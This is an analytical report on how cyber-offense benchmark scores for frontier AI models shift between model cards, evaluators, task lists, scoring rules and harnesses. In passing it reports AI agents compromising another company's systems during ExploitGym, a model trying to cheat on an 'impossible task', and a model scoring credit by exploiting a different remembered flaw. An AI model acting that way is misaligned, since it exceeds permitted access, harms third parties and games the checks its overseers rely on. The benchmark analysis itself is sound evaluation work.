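SpaceXAI published two versions of the Grok 4.5 card in one week, with very different charts of CyberGym scores. The 14 July version listed Grok 4.5 at 80.4%, GPT-5.5 at 73.7% and Opus 4.8 at 0.0%. A note said that Anthropic's models had refused to reproduce any vulnerabilities. SpaceXAI had run its own model without safeguards, so the gap between Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 did not measure a difference in ability.

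In the revision of 20 July, SpaceXAI replaced the zero with the 78.1% from Anthropic's own card and added several other models. Grok 4.5 dropped from first of three to third of six, with its score unchanged. SpaceXAI explained that it now used results from other developers' cards, obtained without safeguards where possible, to avoid losing information to refusals. This was a clear improvement, but the revised card doesn't record the earlier zero, so anyone who copied that figure couldn't learn from the new card that it had changed.

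The scores moved again in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| Model | CyberGym score in the July revision | CyberGym score in the August card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | Not listed | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 81.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 83.6% |

Grok 4.6 is 0.7 points worse than Grok 4.5 if each model's score comes from its own card, but 0.7 points better if both scores come from the August card. The August comparison is better because SpaceXAI probably reran Grok 4.5 under the newer conditions. Neither comparison supports a claim about progress, because with about 1,500 tasks and scores near 80%, the choice of tasks alone gives each score a standard error of about one point.

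The change to GPT-5.5's score has a larger effect. Grok 4.5 was 6.7 points ahead of GPT-5.5 in July and 2.8 points behind in August. SpaceXAI may have used a figure from its own tests in July and OpenAI's figure in August, but it doesn't say. The higher figure is plausible, since SiliconANGLE (2026) had reported 81.9% in May for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a related model for security work. Unlike most cards, the August card has a changelog, but it covers only the five days since that card's first version. It lists a correction to HackerBench and doesn't mention CyberGym.

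The August card is easier to use in other ways. SpaceXAI added CVE-Bench and SecureCodeReview, an internal test of secure coding. It gave scores for Grok 4.5 on both, so readers can see a rise from 35.2% to 39.8% on CVE-Bench and from 49.4% to 58.7% on SecureCodeReview.

WMDP-Cyber also returned in the August card, which included the Grok 4.5 score missing from that model's own July card. Grok 4.5 scored 83.2%, about eight points below the 91% for April's Grok 4.20. SpaceXAI did not explain the July omission or the drop. Grok 4.6 scored 90.1%, about seven points above Grok 4.5 and roughly level with Grok 4.20. A reader of the August card alone would see the gain but not Grok 4.20's score. The company has since released Grok 4.7, in September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

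### Meta, and one benchmark under many settings

Meta numbered its test suites, called CyberSecEval, before Google DeepMind did. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* describes Meta's studies of the Llama models as concentrating on how much the models could help malicious people. A human uplift study of that kind compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. The percentage of CTF challenges a model solves can't continue that measurement, because a model that solves few challenges alone may still be a useful assistant, and an expert may gain nothing from a model that solves many.

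Meta tested its Code World Model on Cybench. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a score of 25% on the 40 challenges, without hints, at pass@10. The model matched Qwen3-Coder and scored below gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. All the models compared scored between 17% and 27%.

That comparison is sound because Meta tested the models together. Comparing its 25% with other developers' Cybench scores is harder.

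| Model | Cybench score | Challenges | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 25% | 40 | pass@10 |
| Grok 4 | 43% | 40 | "Unguided success rate", attempts not stated |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 39% | Not stated | The same |
| Grok 4.20 | 53% | Not stated | The same |
| Sonnet 4.5, in Anthropic's February cards | 60% | 37 | pass@1 |
| Mythos Preview | 100% | 35 | pass@1 |

Readers can still conclude with some confidence that Sonnet 4.5 is better at these challenges than Meta's Code World Model. A model's pass@10 is never lower than its pass@1 on the same challenges, so the Code World Model succeeded in at most 25% of single attempts. Even if it failed all three challenges that Anthropic left out, its score on the other 37 would be at most 27%. Sonnet 4.5 scored 60% with one attempt at each. Only a much weaker harness on Meta's side could otherwise explain a gap of at least 33 points.

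The same reasoning doesn't work for Grok 4. It was at least 18 points ahead of Meta's model if its 43% is a single-attempt rate, but the true gap could be much smaller if xAI gave it many attempts and counted any success. xAI could have resolved this by including one more number in its card.

Meta attributes the low scores in its report's table to "the current limitations of frontier LLMs", but that conclusion holds only for the models it tested. Anthropic had already published far higher scores, including Mythos Preview's perfect score in April 2026.

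The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes Mythos Preview as the first model to complete every task in Cybench, but Anthropic ran it on only 35 of the 40 tasks. LLM Stats' *CyBench*, a public leaderboard, combines scores from different test settings. It lists only Mythos Preview at 100% and Grok 4.1 Thinking at 39%, and omits the 53% that xAI published for Grok 4.20.

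## Public exploit benchmarks that change under one name

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped using its two July tests for the High level, CVE-Bench and a set of 63 capture-the-flag challenges introduced that month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists both as retired because of saturation. OpenAI replaced them with four public benchmarks: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro and SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering. It also added two internal tests and no longer listed the cyber range. Astra, the company's new flagship, was its first model to reach the Critical level.

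Scores from a public benchmark may not be comparable, even though anyone can run it on any model. Tests under the same benchmark name can use different scoring rules, time limits and software around the model, and sometimes different tasks.

### What 100% on ExploitBench means

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build a working attack. Software checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers. The lowest tier is reaching the flawed code, and the highest includes running code of the attacker's choice (full code execution). Lee and Brumley wanted to give partial credit because a pass-or-fail score doesn't show where a model got stuck.

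Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A flaw counted toward a tier if the model reached that tier at least once. Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did so in the main setting.

OpenAI reports the results as one percentage. In its July card for GPT-5.6, it counted the distinct capabilities a model showed on each flaw across five attempts, divided by 16, and averaged over the 41 flaws. In September it began giving a model full marks on a flaw if any attempt achieved full code execution. OpenAI disclosed this rule along with a change to its testing infrastructure, and wrote that the two changes together raised scores slightly.

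The exception can greatly raise a strong model's score. The benchmark's own software ends an attempt once the model achieves code execution, and by then the model may not have demonstrated every lesser capability. A model that showed 12 of the 16 capabilities on every flaw, including code execution, would score 75% under the July rule and 100% under the September one. A model that never achieves code execution gets the same score under both.

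Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. Full marks require code execution under either part of the September rule, so Astra must have achieved it on all 41 tasks at least once in five attempts. This count can be roughly compared with Mythos Preview's 18 of 41. Two extra attempts and a different harness could explain part of the 23-task gap, but probably not all of it. GPT-6 Sol's 81.7% and GPT-6 Luna's 43.4% can't be converted to task counts, because they may include any mixture of complete exploits and partial progress.

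Astra's perfect score doesn't mean it exploited all 41 flaws. OpenAI believes the results may be inflated because the model had seen old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. ExploitBench still gave it credit because the benchmark's final check only tests whether the model's code ran.

Lee and Brumley describe all their bugs as reported in 2024 or later, but the flaw in OpenAI's example has an identifier from 2023. The most likely explanation is loose wording in the paper, which also mentions a "historical" group of bugs. OpenAI could resolve the discrepancy by listing the tasks it ran.

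### Twenty newer flaws and a misplaced score

Because of the contamination, OpenAI built a second test, "ExploitBench - Internal Port (June–August 2026)". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as a set of 20 more recently disclosed, high-severity V8 vulnerabilities. Astra scored 31.5% on it, GPT-6 Sol 5.5% and GPT-6 Luna 0%.

| Version | Flaws | Attempts per flaw | What earns credit | Scores given in text |
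|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Brumley, May 2026 | 41 | 3 | Each tier, counted separately | Full code execution: Mythos Preview 18 of 41, GPT-5.5 none |
| GPT-5.6 card, July 2026 | 41 | 5 | Share of 16 capabilities | Chart only |
| GPT-6 card, September 2026 | 41 | 5 | The same, with full marks for code execution | Astra 100%, GPT-6 Sol 81.7%, GPT-6 Luna 43.4% |
| Internal Port, September 2026 | 20 | Not stated | Full code execution | Astra 31.5%, GPT-6 Sol 5.5%, GPT-6 Luna 0% |

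Some of Astra's drop from 100% to 31.5% may come from a difference in scoring, so the drop doesn't measure how much Astra gained from remembering old flaws. The 31.5% can't be the share of the 20 flaws that Astra exploited, because that would be 6.3 flaws. Ten attempts at each flaw would fit both published scores, with 63 successes in 200 for Astra and 11 in 200 for GPT-6 Sol. If so, the Internal Port score is an average over attempts, while the public score takes the best of five. OpenAI could separate the effects of scoring and memory by publishing Astra's average success rate on the 41 older flaws.

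OpenAI introduced the two sets in consecutive paragraphs on 1 September. Their similar names make them easy to confuse, and a week later at least one writer had merged them. Veiseh (2026), in *How Good Is GPT-6 Astra For Cybersecurity?*, a blog post by the head of a security company, gives the 100% as Astra's score on "a benchmark of 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities". A reader would think that Astra had exploited all 20 recent flaws, when its published success rate on them was under a third. Anyone who compared this supposed 20-flaw benchmark with the 41 flaws in the July card would also wrongly conclude that the public task set had shrunk.

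### The same flaws with different software

The harness can also affect scores, even when the task set and scoring rule stay the same. Lee and Brumley measured its effect by running every model twice on the same 41 flaws, once in a harness that left the model alone and once in a harness that sent it reminders, for example to submit partial work or to keep going when it stopped early. They also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

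The middle tier of the benchmark requires controlled access to memory inside V8's protective sandbox. GPT-5.5 reached it on 13 flaws without reminders, 22 with them and 20 in Codex. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 flaws without reminders to eight with them, partly because more of its runs ended in server errors. Gemini therefore leads GPT-5.5 by three flaws under the harness without reminders but trails by 14 under the one with them. GPT-5.5's only full code execution came in Codex, at about a fifth of the cost per run.

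Reminders helped one model and hurt another, so an analyst cannot correct for the harness by subtracting the same amount from every score. The analyst would need to run each model with and without reminders.

The choice of budget unit, such as turns or time, has a similar effect. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a time limit penalises a model whose provider has slow servers that day. Among models that reached a given tier, the number of turns needed differed by at most about a factor of two, but the time differed by more than a factor of ten.

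### ExploitGym: 39.5%, then 30.3%

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into full code execution. With one attempt of up to two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4%).

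| Published | Tasks | Time limit | Scores given in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | 898 | 2 hours | Mythos Preview 17.5%, GPT-5.5 13.4% |
| News report, June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | GPT-5.5-Cyber 25.95% (preview) and 39.5% (update) |
| GPT-5.6 card, July 2026 | 869 | 2 and 6 hours | Chart only |
| GPT-6 card, September 2026 | 869 | None, but a token limit | GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, GPT-6 Sol 22.1%, GPT-6 Luna 11.6% |

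The June scores come from CyberMaterial, a security news site. OpenAI's newer flagship scored nine points lower than GPT-5.5-Cyber, the security version of its predecessor. The newer model may really be worse at this task, since GPT-5.5-Cyber is specialised. The gap could also come from differences in settings, although some of these matter much more than others.

The difference in task lists can't explain the gap between 39.5% and 30.3%. OpenAI's version has 18 fewer tasks on ordinary programs, four fewer on V8 and seven fewer on the kernel, and neither card gives a reason. The June scores probably used the longer list, which has 898 tasks. A single run with 233 successes on that list gives 25.95%. No single run on the 869-task list could give that score, though an average of several runs could. On the longer list, 39.5% is about 355 successes, so removing 29 tasks could only move that score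 to between 37.5% and 40.9%.

The rule for success could explain the whole difference in scores. Wang and colleagues count an exploit only if an AI judge finds that it used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on 210 tasks but used the intended flaw on only 120 of them, so without the judge its score would be 23.4% instead of 13.4%. CyberMaterial's report doesn't specify which rule the June scores follow.

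Raising the time limit from two hours to six also widens the gap between a strong model and a weak one. When Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

Security defences make the largest difference to ExploitGym scores. The main results come from targets with standard protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched them on and reran the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. OpenAI didn't state whether the protections were on when it described ExploitGym in July and September. It probably kept the default of leaving them off, because a score of 30.3% with them on would be a very large advance.

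In September OpenAI also moved to an updated "v1" of the benchmark, which keeps the test environment offline and blocks the installation of extra software to limit cheating and escapes. These restrictions were necessary because in July OpenAI's agents had compromised another company's systems while running ExploitGym. But a model that can't fetch tools may score lower, so v1 scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

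Scores from the September card are much safer to compare with one another, but their ranking still depends on the token budget. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score is eight points higher than GPT-6 Sol's, while GPT-6 Sol does better when the two use similar numbers of output tokens. OpenAI plots both models' scores against output tokens, which is more informative than either model's best score.

### SEC-bench Pro and CVE-Bench

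OpenAI used the same SEC-bench Pro tasks in its July and September 2026 cards but changed the grader, so the scores are not comparable. The benchmark tests whether models can find flaws in large JavaScript engines. Both cards used the May 2026 version, which has 183 flaws, although the maintainers have since added Linux tasks. OpenAI named the version each time, which is good practice.

In July OpenAI used the benchmark's public grader, but later found that it didn't reliably identify whether a submission exploited the intended flaw, which limited how high scores could go. For September OpenAI had a second AI agent audit each attempt, and OpenAI reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. Astra scored 85.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 79.1% and GPT-6 Sol 66.3%. CyberMaterial reported 69.8% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, before OpenAI announced this change, so part of the rise to GPT-5.6 Sol's 79.1%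 may come from the new grader.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI said it ran 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench version 1.0 because it had trouble moving the test to its own systems. OpenAI's models can still be compared with each other if the same six tasks are always missing, but comparisons with other developers' models are less reliable. A model that scores 90% on 34 tasks could score anywhere from 76.5% to 91.5% on all 40.

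OpenAI also ran CVE-Bench under harder conditions than the benchmark requires, using the zero-day setting without source code, and averaged three attempts. Readers can't compare SpaceXAI's 39.8% for Grok 4.6 on CVE-Bench with OpenAI's results without knowing whether SpaceXAI made the same choices.

### An audit of CyberGym

The tasks themselves can also be faulty, and an audit from November 2026 shows how much this can matter. In CyberGym, a model must produce an input that triggers a known flaw. The input passes if it crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the fixed version. The two versions often differ by several repairs, so an input that triggers a different repaired flaw also passes.

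Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined all 1,507 CyberGym tasks. They took the flaw behind the crash in each task's original crash report as the intended one, then checked whether the description, the patch and the two program versions agreed with it. A language model labelled every task twice. Its labels agreed on 1,400 tasks, and human experts settled the other 107. Reviewers who couldn't see the labels rechecked 90 of the 1,400 and changed two.

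In the final count, 338 tasks (22.4%) were inconsistent. In 205 of them, the "fixed" program still contained a flaw that matched the description, so a correct answer might crash both versions and fail. In another 110, the description and patch both concerned a different flaw from the one in the crash report. The other 23 had an error in only the description or only the patch.

Ding and Wu separately tested whether accepted answers triggered the intended flaw, using one complete run of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. The model had passed 1,286 tasks (85.3%). They automatically accepted an answer if it passed and its crash closely matched the original report, and had a language model trace the cause of most of the others. They removed 99 passes, 89 because the answer triggered another flaw and ten because there was too little evidence to judge. That left 1,187 passes (78.8%). Removing only the 89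 would give 79.4%.

Of the 89 passes on the wrong flaw, 39 came from tasks in which the audit had found no problem. Repairing the inconsistent tasks and tightening the scoring rule would therefore change the score in different ways, as the same GLM-5.3 run shows.

| Scoring rule | All 1,507 tasks | The 1,169 tasks with no inconsistency found |
|---|---|---|
| Crash the vulnerable version only | 85.3% | 90.0% |
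| Also trigger the intended flaw | 78.8% | 86.3% |

A developer could defend any of these four numbers as the model's CyberGym score, and the lowest isn't necessarily the most accurate. In the standard setting, the model sees the description but not the crash report, so if the description names the wrong flaw, the model may trigger that flaw by following the description. Of the 89 wrong-flaw passes, 28 came from the 110 tasks whose description and patch both pointed to the wrong flaw. Ding and Wu note that confirming this explanation would require studying what the model did in each run.

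The audit has other limits. Nobody independently checked the verdicts on which flaw each answer triggered, including the 782 automatic matches. The task audit relied mostly on reading code, and the same language model made both passes, so it could have repeated a mistake. The recheck found no errors among 40 tasks labelled consistent, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7.5%. Above all, the 6.6-point reduction comes from one run of one model. Subtracting it from Anthropic's CyberGym scores would be a guess, because another model might trigger the wrong flaw more or less often.

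The run settings also differ too much for a direct comparison with other published scores. GLM-5.3 had four hours per task and no token limit. According to Lee and Brumley, the original CyberGym set-up allowed about 100 steps and $2 per task. GLM-5.3 scored 85.3%, slightly above the 83.8% that Anthropic published for Mythos 5, but this is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is better at this kind of work.

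Testing on only part of the benchmark would add uncertainty. If a developer ran 300 randomly chosen tasks, a score near 85% would have a standard error of about two percentage points, compared with about one point for the full set. A subset chosen for convenience could also be easier than the full set.

### What a comparable score has to state

Readers need six details to compare two scores: the benchmark version, the task list, the scoring rule, the time or token budget, the harness and the checkpoint, including the state of its safeguards. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks without OpenAI's default filters, but the filters blocked every exploit attempt when Wang and colleagues left them on. OpenAI noted that its Astra results reflect "Daybreak Blue" access, a programme that gives approved defenders a model that refuses less.

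The table checks two of OpenAI's September scores against the six details.

| Detail | Astra's 100% on ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.3% on ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Version | No number, but OpenAI notes the new scoring | "v1" |
| Task list | 41 tasks, not named | 869 tasks, not named |
| Scoring rule | Stated in full | Stated in full |
| Time or token budget | Five attempts, with no limit stated on turns, time or tokens | No time limit, and a token limit of unstated size |
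| Harness | "Updated internal execution infrastructure" | Offline, with the agent software not named |
| Checkpoint and safeguards | Daybreak Blue access, checkpoint not named | Possibly a later version than the one tested in July |

OpenAI does best at reporting the scoring rule, the hardest detail for an outsider to guess. The task list would be the easiest gap to close, because the tasks are already public and a developer could publish a pass or fail for each one without leaking anything. Outsiders could then recompute two scores using only the tasks common to both, as they already can with OpenAI's cyber range.

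## Tests run by outside evaluators: Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute

An outside evaluator owns and runs its own tests, so it could give the same one to every company's new models. That would supply the consistent series of results that developers' cards lack. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, appear in the cards often enough to check whether this happens. Both have changed their tests since 2025, but they usually test an older model alongside the new one, which makes their changes easier to correct for than many of the developers' changes.

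### Irregular's three suites

Irregular's Atomic challenges each test a single skill. Irregular later added CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber, which test whole operations and attacks on real products. In the table, percentages are average success rates per attempt, and counts are challenges solved at least once.

| Model and date of card | Turns allowed | Network attack simulation | Vulnerability challenges | Evasion | Atomic challenges solved | CyScenarioBench | FrontierCyber |
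|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 50 | 49% | 35% | 51% | 25 of 36 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4, 2026 | Up to 1,000 | 88% | 73% | 48% | 19 of 22 | 11% (5 of 11) | – |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Not stated | 98% | 92% | 54% | All | 26% (7 of 11) | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Not stated | 98% | 91% | 56% | 22 of 22 | 28% (7 of 11) | 19 of 197 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not stated | 100% | 100% | 52% | 20 of 22 | 59% (9 of 10) | 86 of 226 |

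The Atomic suite changed most between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The turn limit rose from 50 to 1,000, and GPT-5.4 could use compaction. GPT-5's set had 18 easy, 14 medium and 4 hard challenges. OpenAI described GPT-5.4's set as a "subset of a suite" and gave results for 17 medium and 5 hard challenges, with no easy ones.

One category's name also changed, from "Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation" in the GPT-5 card to "Vulnerability Research and Exploitation" for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI no longer listed cryptography among its skills. This may be only a change of wording, or Irregular may have removed some tasks. OpenAI didn't comment.

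The rise from 35% to 73% in that category therefore doesn't measure progress. Removing easy challenges should have lowered the average, while allowing 20 times as many turns should have raised it. On the medium and hard challenges, which give a fairer comparison, GPT-5 solved 8 of 18 and GPT-5.4 solved 19 of 22. If the later set kept all 18 and added four, GPT-5.4 solved at least 15 of the original 18. That is still a large gain, but the extra turns may account for much of it.

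The suite had already changed once. By November 2025, Irregular was using 41 challenges, up from 36 in August, and credited GPT-5 with solving 29, up from 25.

The suite has had 22 medium and hard challenges since GPT-5.4, but it soon became too easy. GPT-5.5 and Sol each solved all 22 at least once. Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, later solved only 20. The two it missed must both be evasion challenges, which test the ability to avoid detection, since it averaged 100% in the other two categories. Evasion is the only category where scores still have much room to rise, and the average there has stayed between 48% and 56% since GPT-5.

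### CyScenarioBench across two developers

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* says the company built a longer test because a model can do well on separate tasks and still fail when it has to put them in order or recover from its own mistakes. Irregular studies real incidents, works out the decisions the attackers faced, and builds new environments around those decisions. Some include simulated employees who respond to attempts at manipulation. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training. It acknowledges that it still measures only coarsely how errors build up over a long operation.

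The early results left plenty of room for higher scores. GPT-5.2 solved one of the 11 challenges, GPT-5.4 five and GPT-5.5 seven.

On the nine challenges that Anthropic ran, Mythos 5 averaged 47.0% and Opus 5 33.7%, while Sol averaged 28% on 11. Suppose Anthropic's nine were among those 11 and Sol always failed the other two. Sol's average on the nine would then be

0.28 × 11 / 9 ≈ 34%

so a difference in tasks can't explain Mythos 5's lead, though a difference in harness or number of attempts might. The same calculation leaves Opus 5 and Sol too close to rank.

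### One model, two sets of scores

Irregular's scores for a model often change when the next model comes out.

| Model | Test | First published | Published with the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | CyScenarioBench | 11% (5 of 11) | 9% (5 of 11) |
| GPT-5.5 | Network attack simulation | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Network attack simulation | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Vulnerability challenges | 91% | 85% |
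| GPT-5.6 Sol | Evasion | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | CyScenarioBench | 28% (7 of 11) | 27% (6 of 10) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FrontierCyber | 19 of 197 | 34 of 226 |

GPT-5.4's drop from 11% to 9% is too large to be a rounding difference, but it could be due to chance. If Irregular made ten attempts at each of the 11 challenges, for example, the drop would be from 12 successes to 10. Irregular first tested a near-final checkpoint and may have rerun the tests on the released model. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) nor the GPT-5.4 card gives a reason. The choice of figure matters little, because GPT-5.5's gain is 17 points over the 9% score and 15 over the 11% score.

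Sol's lower Atomic scores are a bigger problem. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* lists Sol at 94% and 85% in two categories where GPT-5.5 had scored 98% and 92%. A reader comparing those figures would conclude that Sol was the weaker model, but the two were almost level when OpenAI published both models' results together in July.

Irregular doesn't say whether it changed the tasks, the budget or the checkpoint. OpenAI had released a revised Sol in August, and Irregular may have tested that version. OpenAI also reports that Irregular ran the September tests without public internet access, a restriction it hadn't mentioned in July. Either change could lower a score, and so could chance. If each category had about 100 attempts, any one of the three drops could easily be luck, but all three falling by four to six points together would be more surprising.

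A simpler explanation for the change in Sol's CyScenarioBench result is that Irregular removed one challenge, though Irregular hasn't confirmed this. Removing a challenge that Sol solved in roughly 30% to 50% of its attempts would, with no other change, turn 7 of 11 into 6 of 10 and 28% into 27%.

OpenAI left Sol's new Atomic scores out of the Astra card, so anyone who reads only the cards has to compare Astra with Sol's July scores. On that comparison, Astra scores nine points higher than Sol on vulnerability challenges and four points lower on evasion. In Irregular's comparison, Astra scores 15 points higher on vulnerability challenges and one point higher on evasion. A reader of the cards could therefore conclude that Astra got worse at evasion, although Irregular calls that score "essentially unchanged".

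Adding up the changes from each side-by-side comparison doesn't produce a reliable long series either. On vulnerability challenges, GPT-5.4 started at 73%, and the next three models changed the score by +19, −1 and +15 points, which adds up to an impossible 106%. The extra six points arise because Sol scored 91% in one comparison and 85% in another.

### FrontierCyber changes by design

In FrontierCyber, a model attacks real phones, databases and other products, usually in their current versions. These products contain no planted flaws. The model gets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and has to work out how to achieve it.

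A challenge in a test like this may get harder after a vendor repairs a flaw, or easier after a flaw becomes public. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* therefore uses "snapshots", each of which fixes the challenges, software versions and scoring at a given time. Irregular says models are comparable only if they run on the same snapshot at the same time. A June run can't be compared with a September run on the same snapshot, because someone may have published a useful flaw in between.

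Sol's two results show why the rule is needed. It solved 9.6% of the challenges in the July results and 15.0% in September's. Astra solved 38.1%, 23 points more than Sol in the same snapshot but over 28 points more than Sol in July. With 226 challenges, the 23-point gap is far too large to be luck. Irregular confirms that both models had the same snapshot, though its report doesn't give the dates of the runs.

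The difficulty labels are less reliable than the totals. Irregular has to predict how hard a challenge will be because nobody knows the solution in advance. In September Sol solved 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium and 17% of Hard. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular warns that individual predictions can be wrong and advises reading results across the whole suite.

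Unlike OpenAI's own cyber tests, FrontierCyber has a clear rule for when not to compare scores. But it can't produce a long series of comparable scores unless Irregular keeps retesting old models.

### The UK institute's tasks and ranges

AISI has two kinds of cyber test. Its "narrow" tasks cover individual skills such as reverse engineering, cryptography and web attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a news summary of AISI's report on that model, reports 95 narrow tasks. By July 2026 there were 96.

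AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by who could typically solve them: a technical non-expert, an apprentice with about one to three years in security, a practitioner with three to ten years, or an expert with more than ten.

AISI also runs cyber ranges. The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it when AISI published its GPT-5.5 report. Like OpenAI's cyber range, both ranges have no active defenders.

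The same range can be scored in several ways. OpenAI reports in its cards how many of ten attempts reached the end of The Last Ones. AISI also plots the average number of steps completed, which shows differences between models that never finish. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and uses five runs. The average number of steps can't be converted into a completion rate, because a model could reach step 30 every time and never finish.

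### GPT-5.5 in three documents

GPT-5.5 has three different AISI scores on expert tasks.

| Document | Expert tasks, average per attempt | The Last Ones, runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 1 of 10 |
| AISI's own report, as summarised by Digital Watch | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 85.0% ± 11.6 | 2 of 10 |

The first two rows differ only slightly. The published averages are all consistent with 105 attempts, five at each of 21 expert tasks. If that is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded 70 times according to OpenAI and 75 times according to AISI. The range results differ by one run.

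The test probably didn't change between the two documents, since GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% in both. The most likely explanation is that AISI tested GPT-5.5 again, or finished its testing, after OpenAI had prepared the card. The scores may also come from different checkpoints, since AISI had access to one representative of the launch version and another that refused fewer requests. Neither OpenAI's card nor the Digital Watch summary explains the difference.

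The difference is small, but it changes the ranking. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, which is higher than OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 but lower than AISI's. The figure 71.4% also appears in OpenAI's card, but as GPT-5.4's pass@5 score, so the two results are easy to confuse.

The 85.0% in July is harder to explain. AISI probably removed a task, because the figure fits 20 tasks with five attempts each but not 105 attempts. Out of 105, 89 successes would give 84.8% and 90 would give 85.7%. But even if GPT-5.5 had always failed the removed task, dropping it would raise 71.4% only to 75%, so something else must account for the other ten points.

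A larger computing budget is one possible explanation. In April AISI allowed 50 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, and scores were still rising at that limit. AISI may also have improved the harness, replaced some tasks or tested a later version of the model. OpenAI's July card doesn't say which.

The card gives a sound comparison because it lists AISI's figures for GPT-5.5 and Sol side by side. Sol scored 95.0%, ten points more than GPT-5.5. Using the score from GPT-5.5's own card instead would make the gain 28 points.

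### Comparing developers on the same suite

AISI's suite is most useful for comparing models from different companies, since one team tests them all. On the expert tasks, Digital Watch lists GPT-5.5 at 71.4%, Mythos Preview at 68.6%, GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 48.6%. The first two are effectively tied, since they differ by only three successes in 105 attempts, and the last two are also effectively tied. The gap between the two pairs is more likely to reflect a real difference in ability.

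Results on The Last Ones support a similar reading. By April, Mythos Preview had completed 3 of 10 runs, GPT-5.5 one or two, and GPT-5.4 none. The difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is not meaningful. Sol then completed 7 of 10. If Sol and GPT-5.5 were equally able, a result of 7 to 2 or better in Sol's favour would happen about 3% of the time.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. On narrow tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On the range The Last Ones, it gets about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

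For the comparison on narrow tasks, AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to include older results. It then checked the conclusion on all 96 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million per attempt. The open models still matched the same closed ones. This is a good way to handle a growing test because it keeps the old series of results and shows whether the added tasks would change the conclusion.

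Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers that model on all three of the company's suites, so Irregular could also build a series of results across developers. For FrontierCyber, Irregular's own rule would require it to run the other companies' models at the same time.

The 70 older tasks that AISI keeps for historical comparison still suit open models, but a comparison of the strongest closed models has to rely on the newer expert tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the levels below expert, and only 8 of the 70 older tasks are at expert level. A model that solves the other 62 therefore scores about 89% even if it fails all eight.

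Those are nearly saturated as well. A model that solved 19 of 20 tasks on every attempt and never solved the other would get exactly Sol's published score of 95.0%, with the same margin of 9.8 points. AISI also mentions an "impossible task" on which Sol tried to cheat. If that was the unsolved task, Sol had reached the highest possible score.

By July AISI had added another range, Doing Life, which has 23 steps and stronger security settings, including antivirus software on every machine. Neither Sol nor GPT-5.5 completed it. Sol reached step 21 in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in one. AISI ran both models on the old range as well, so readers can compare their results across the two.

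### Private tasks and selected results

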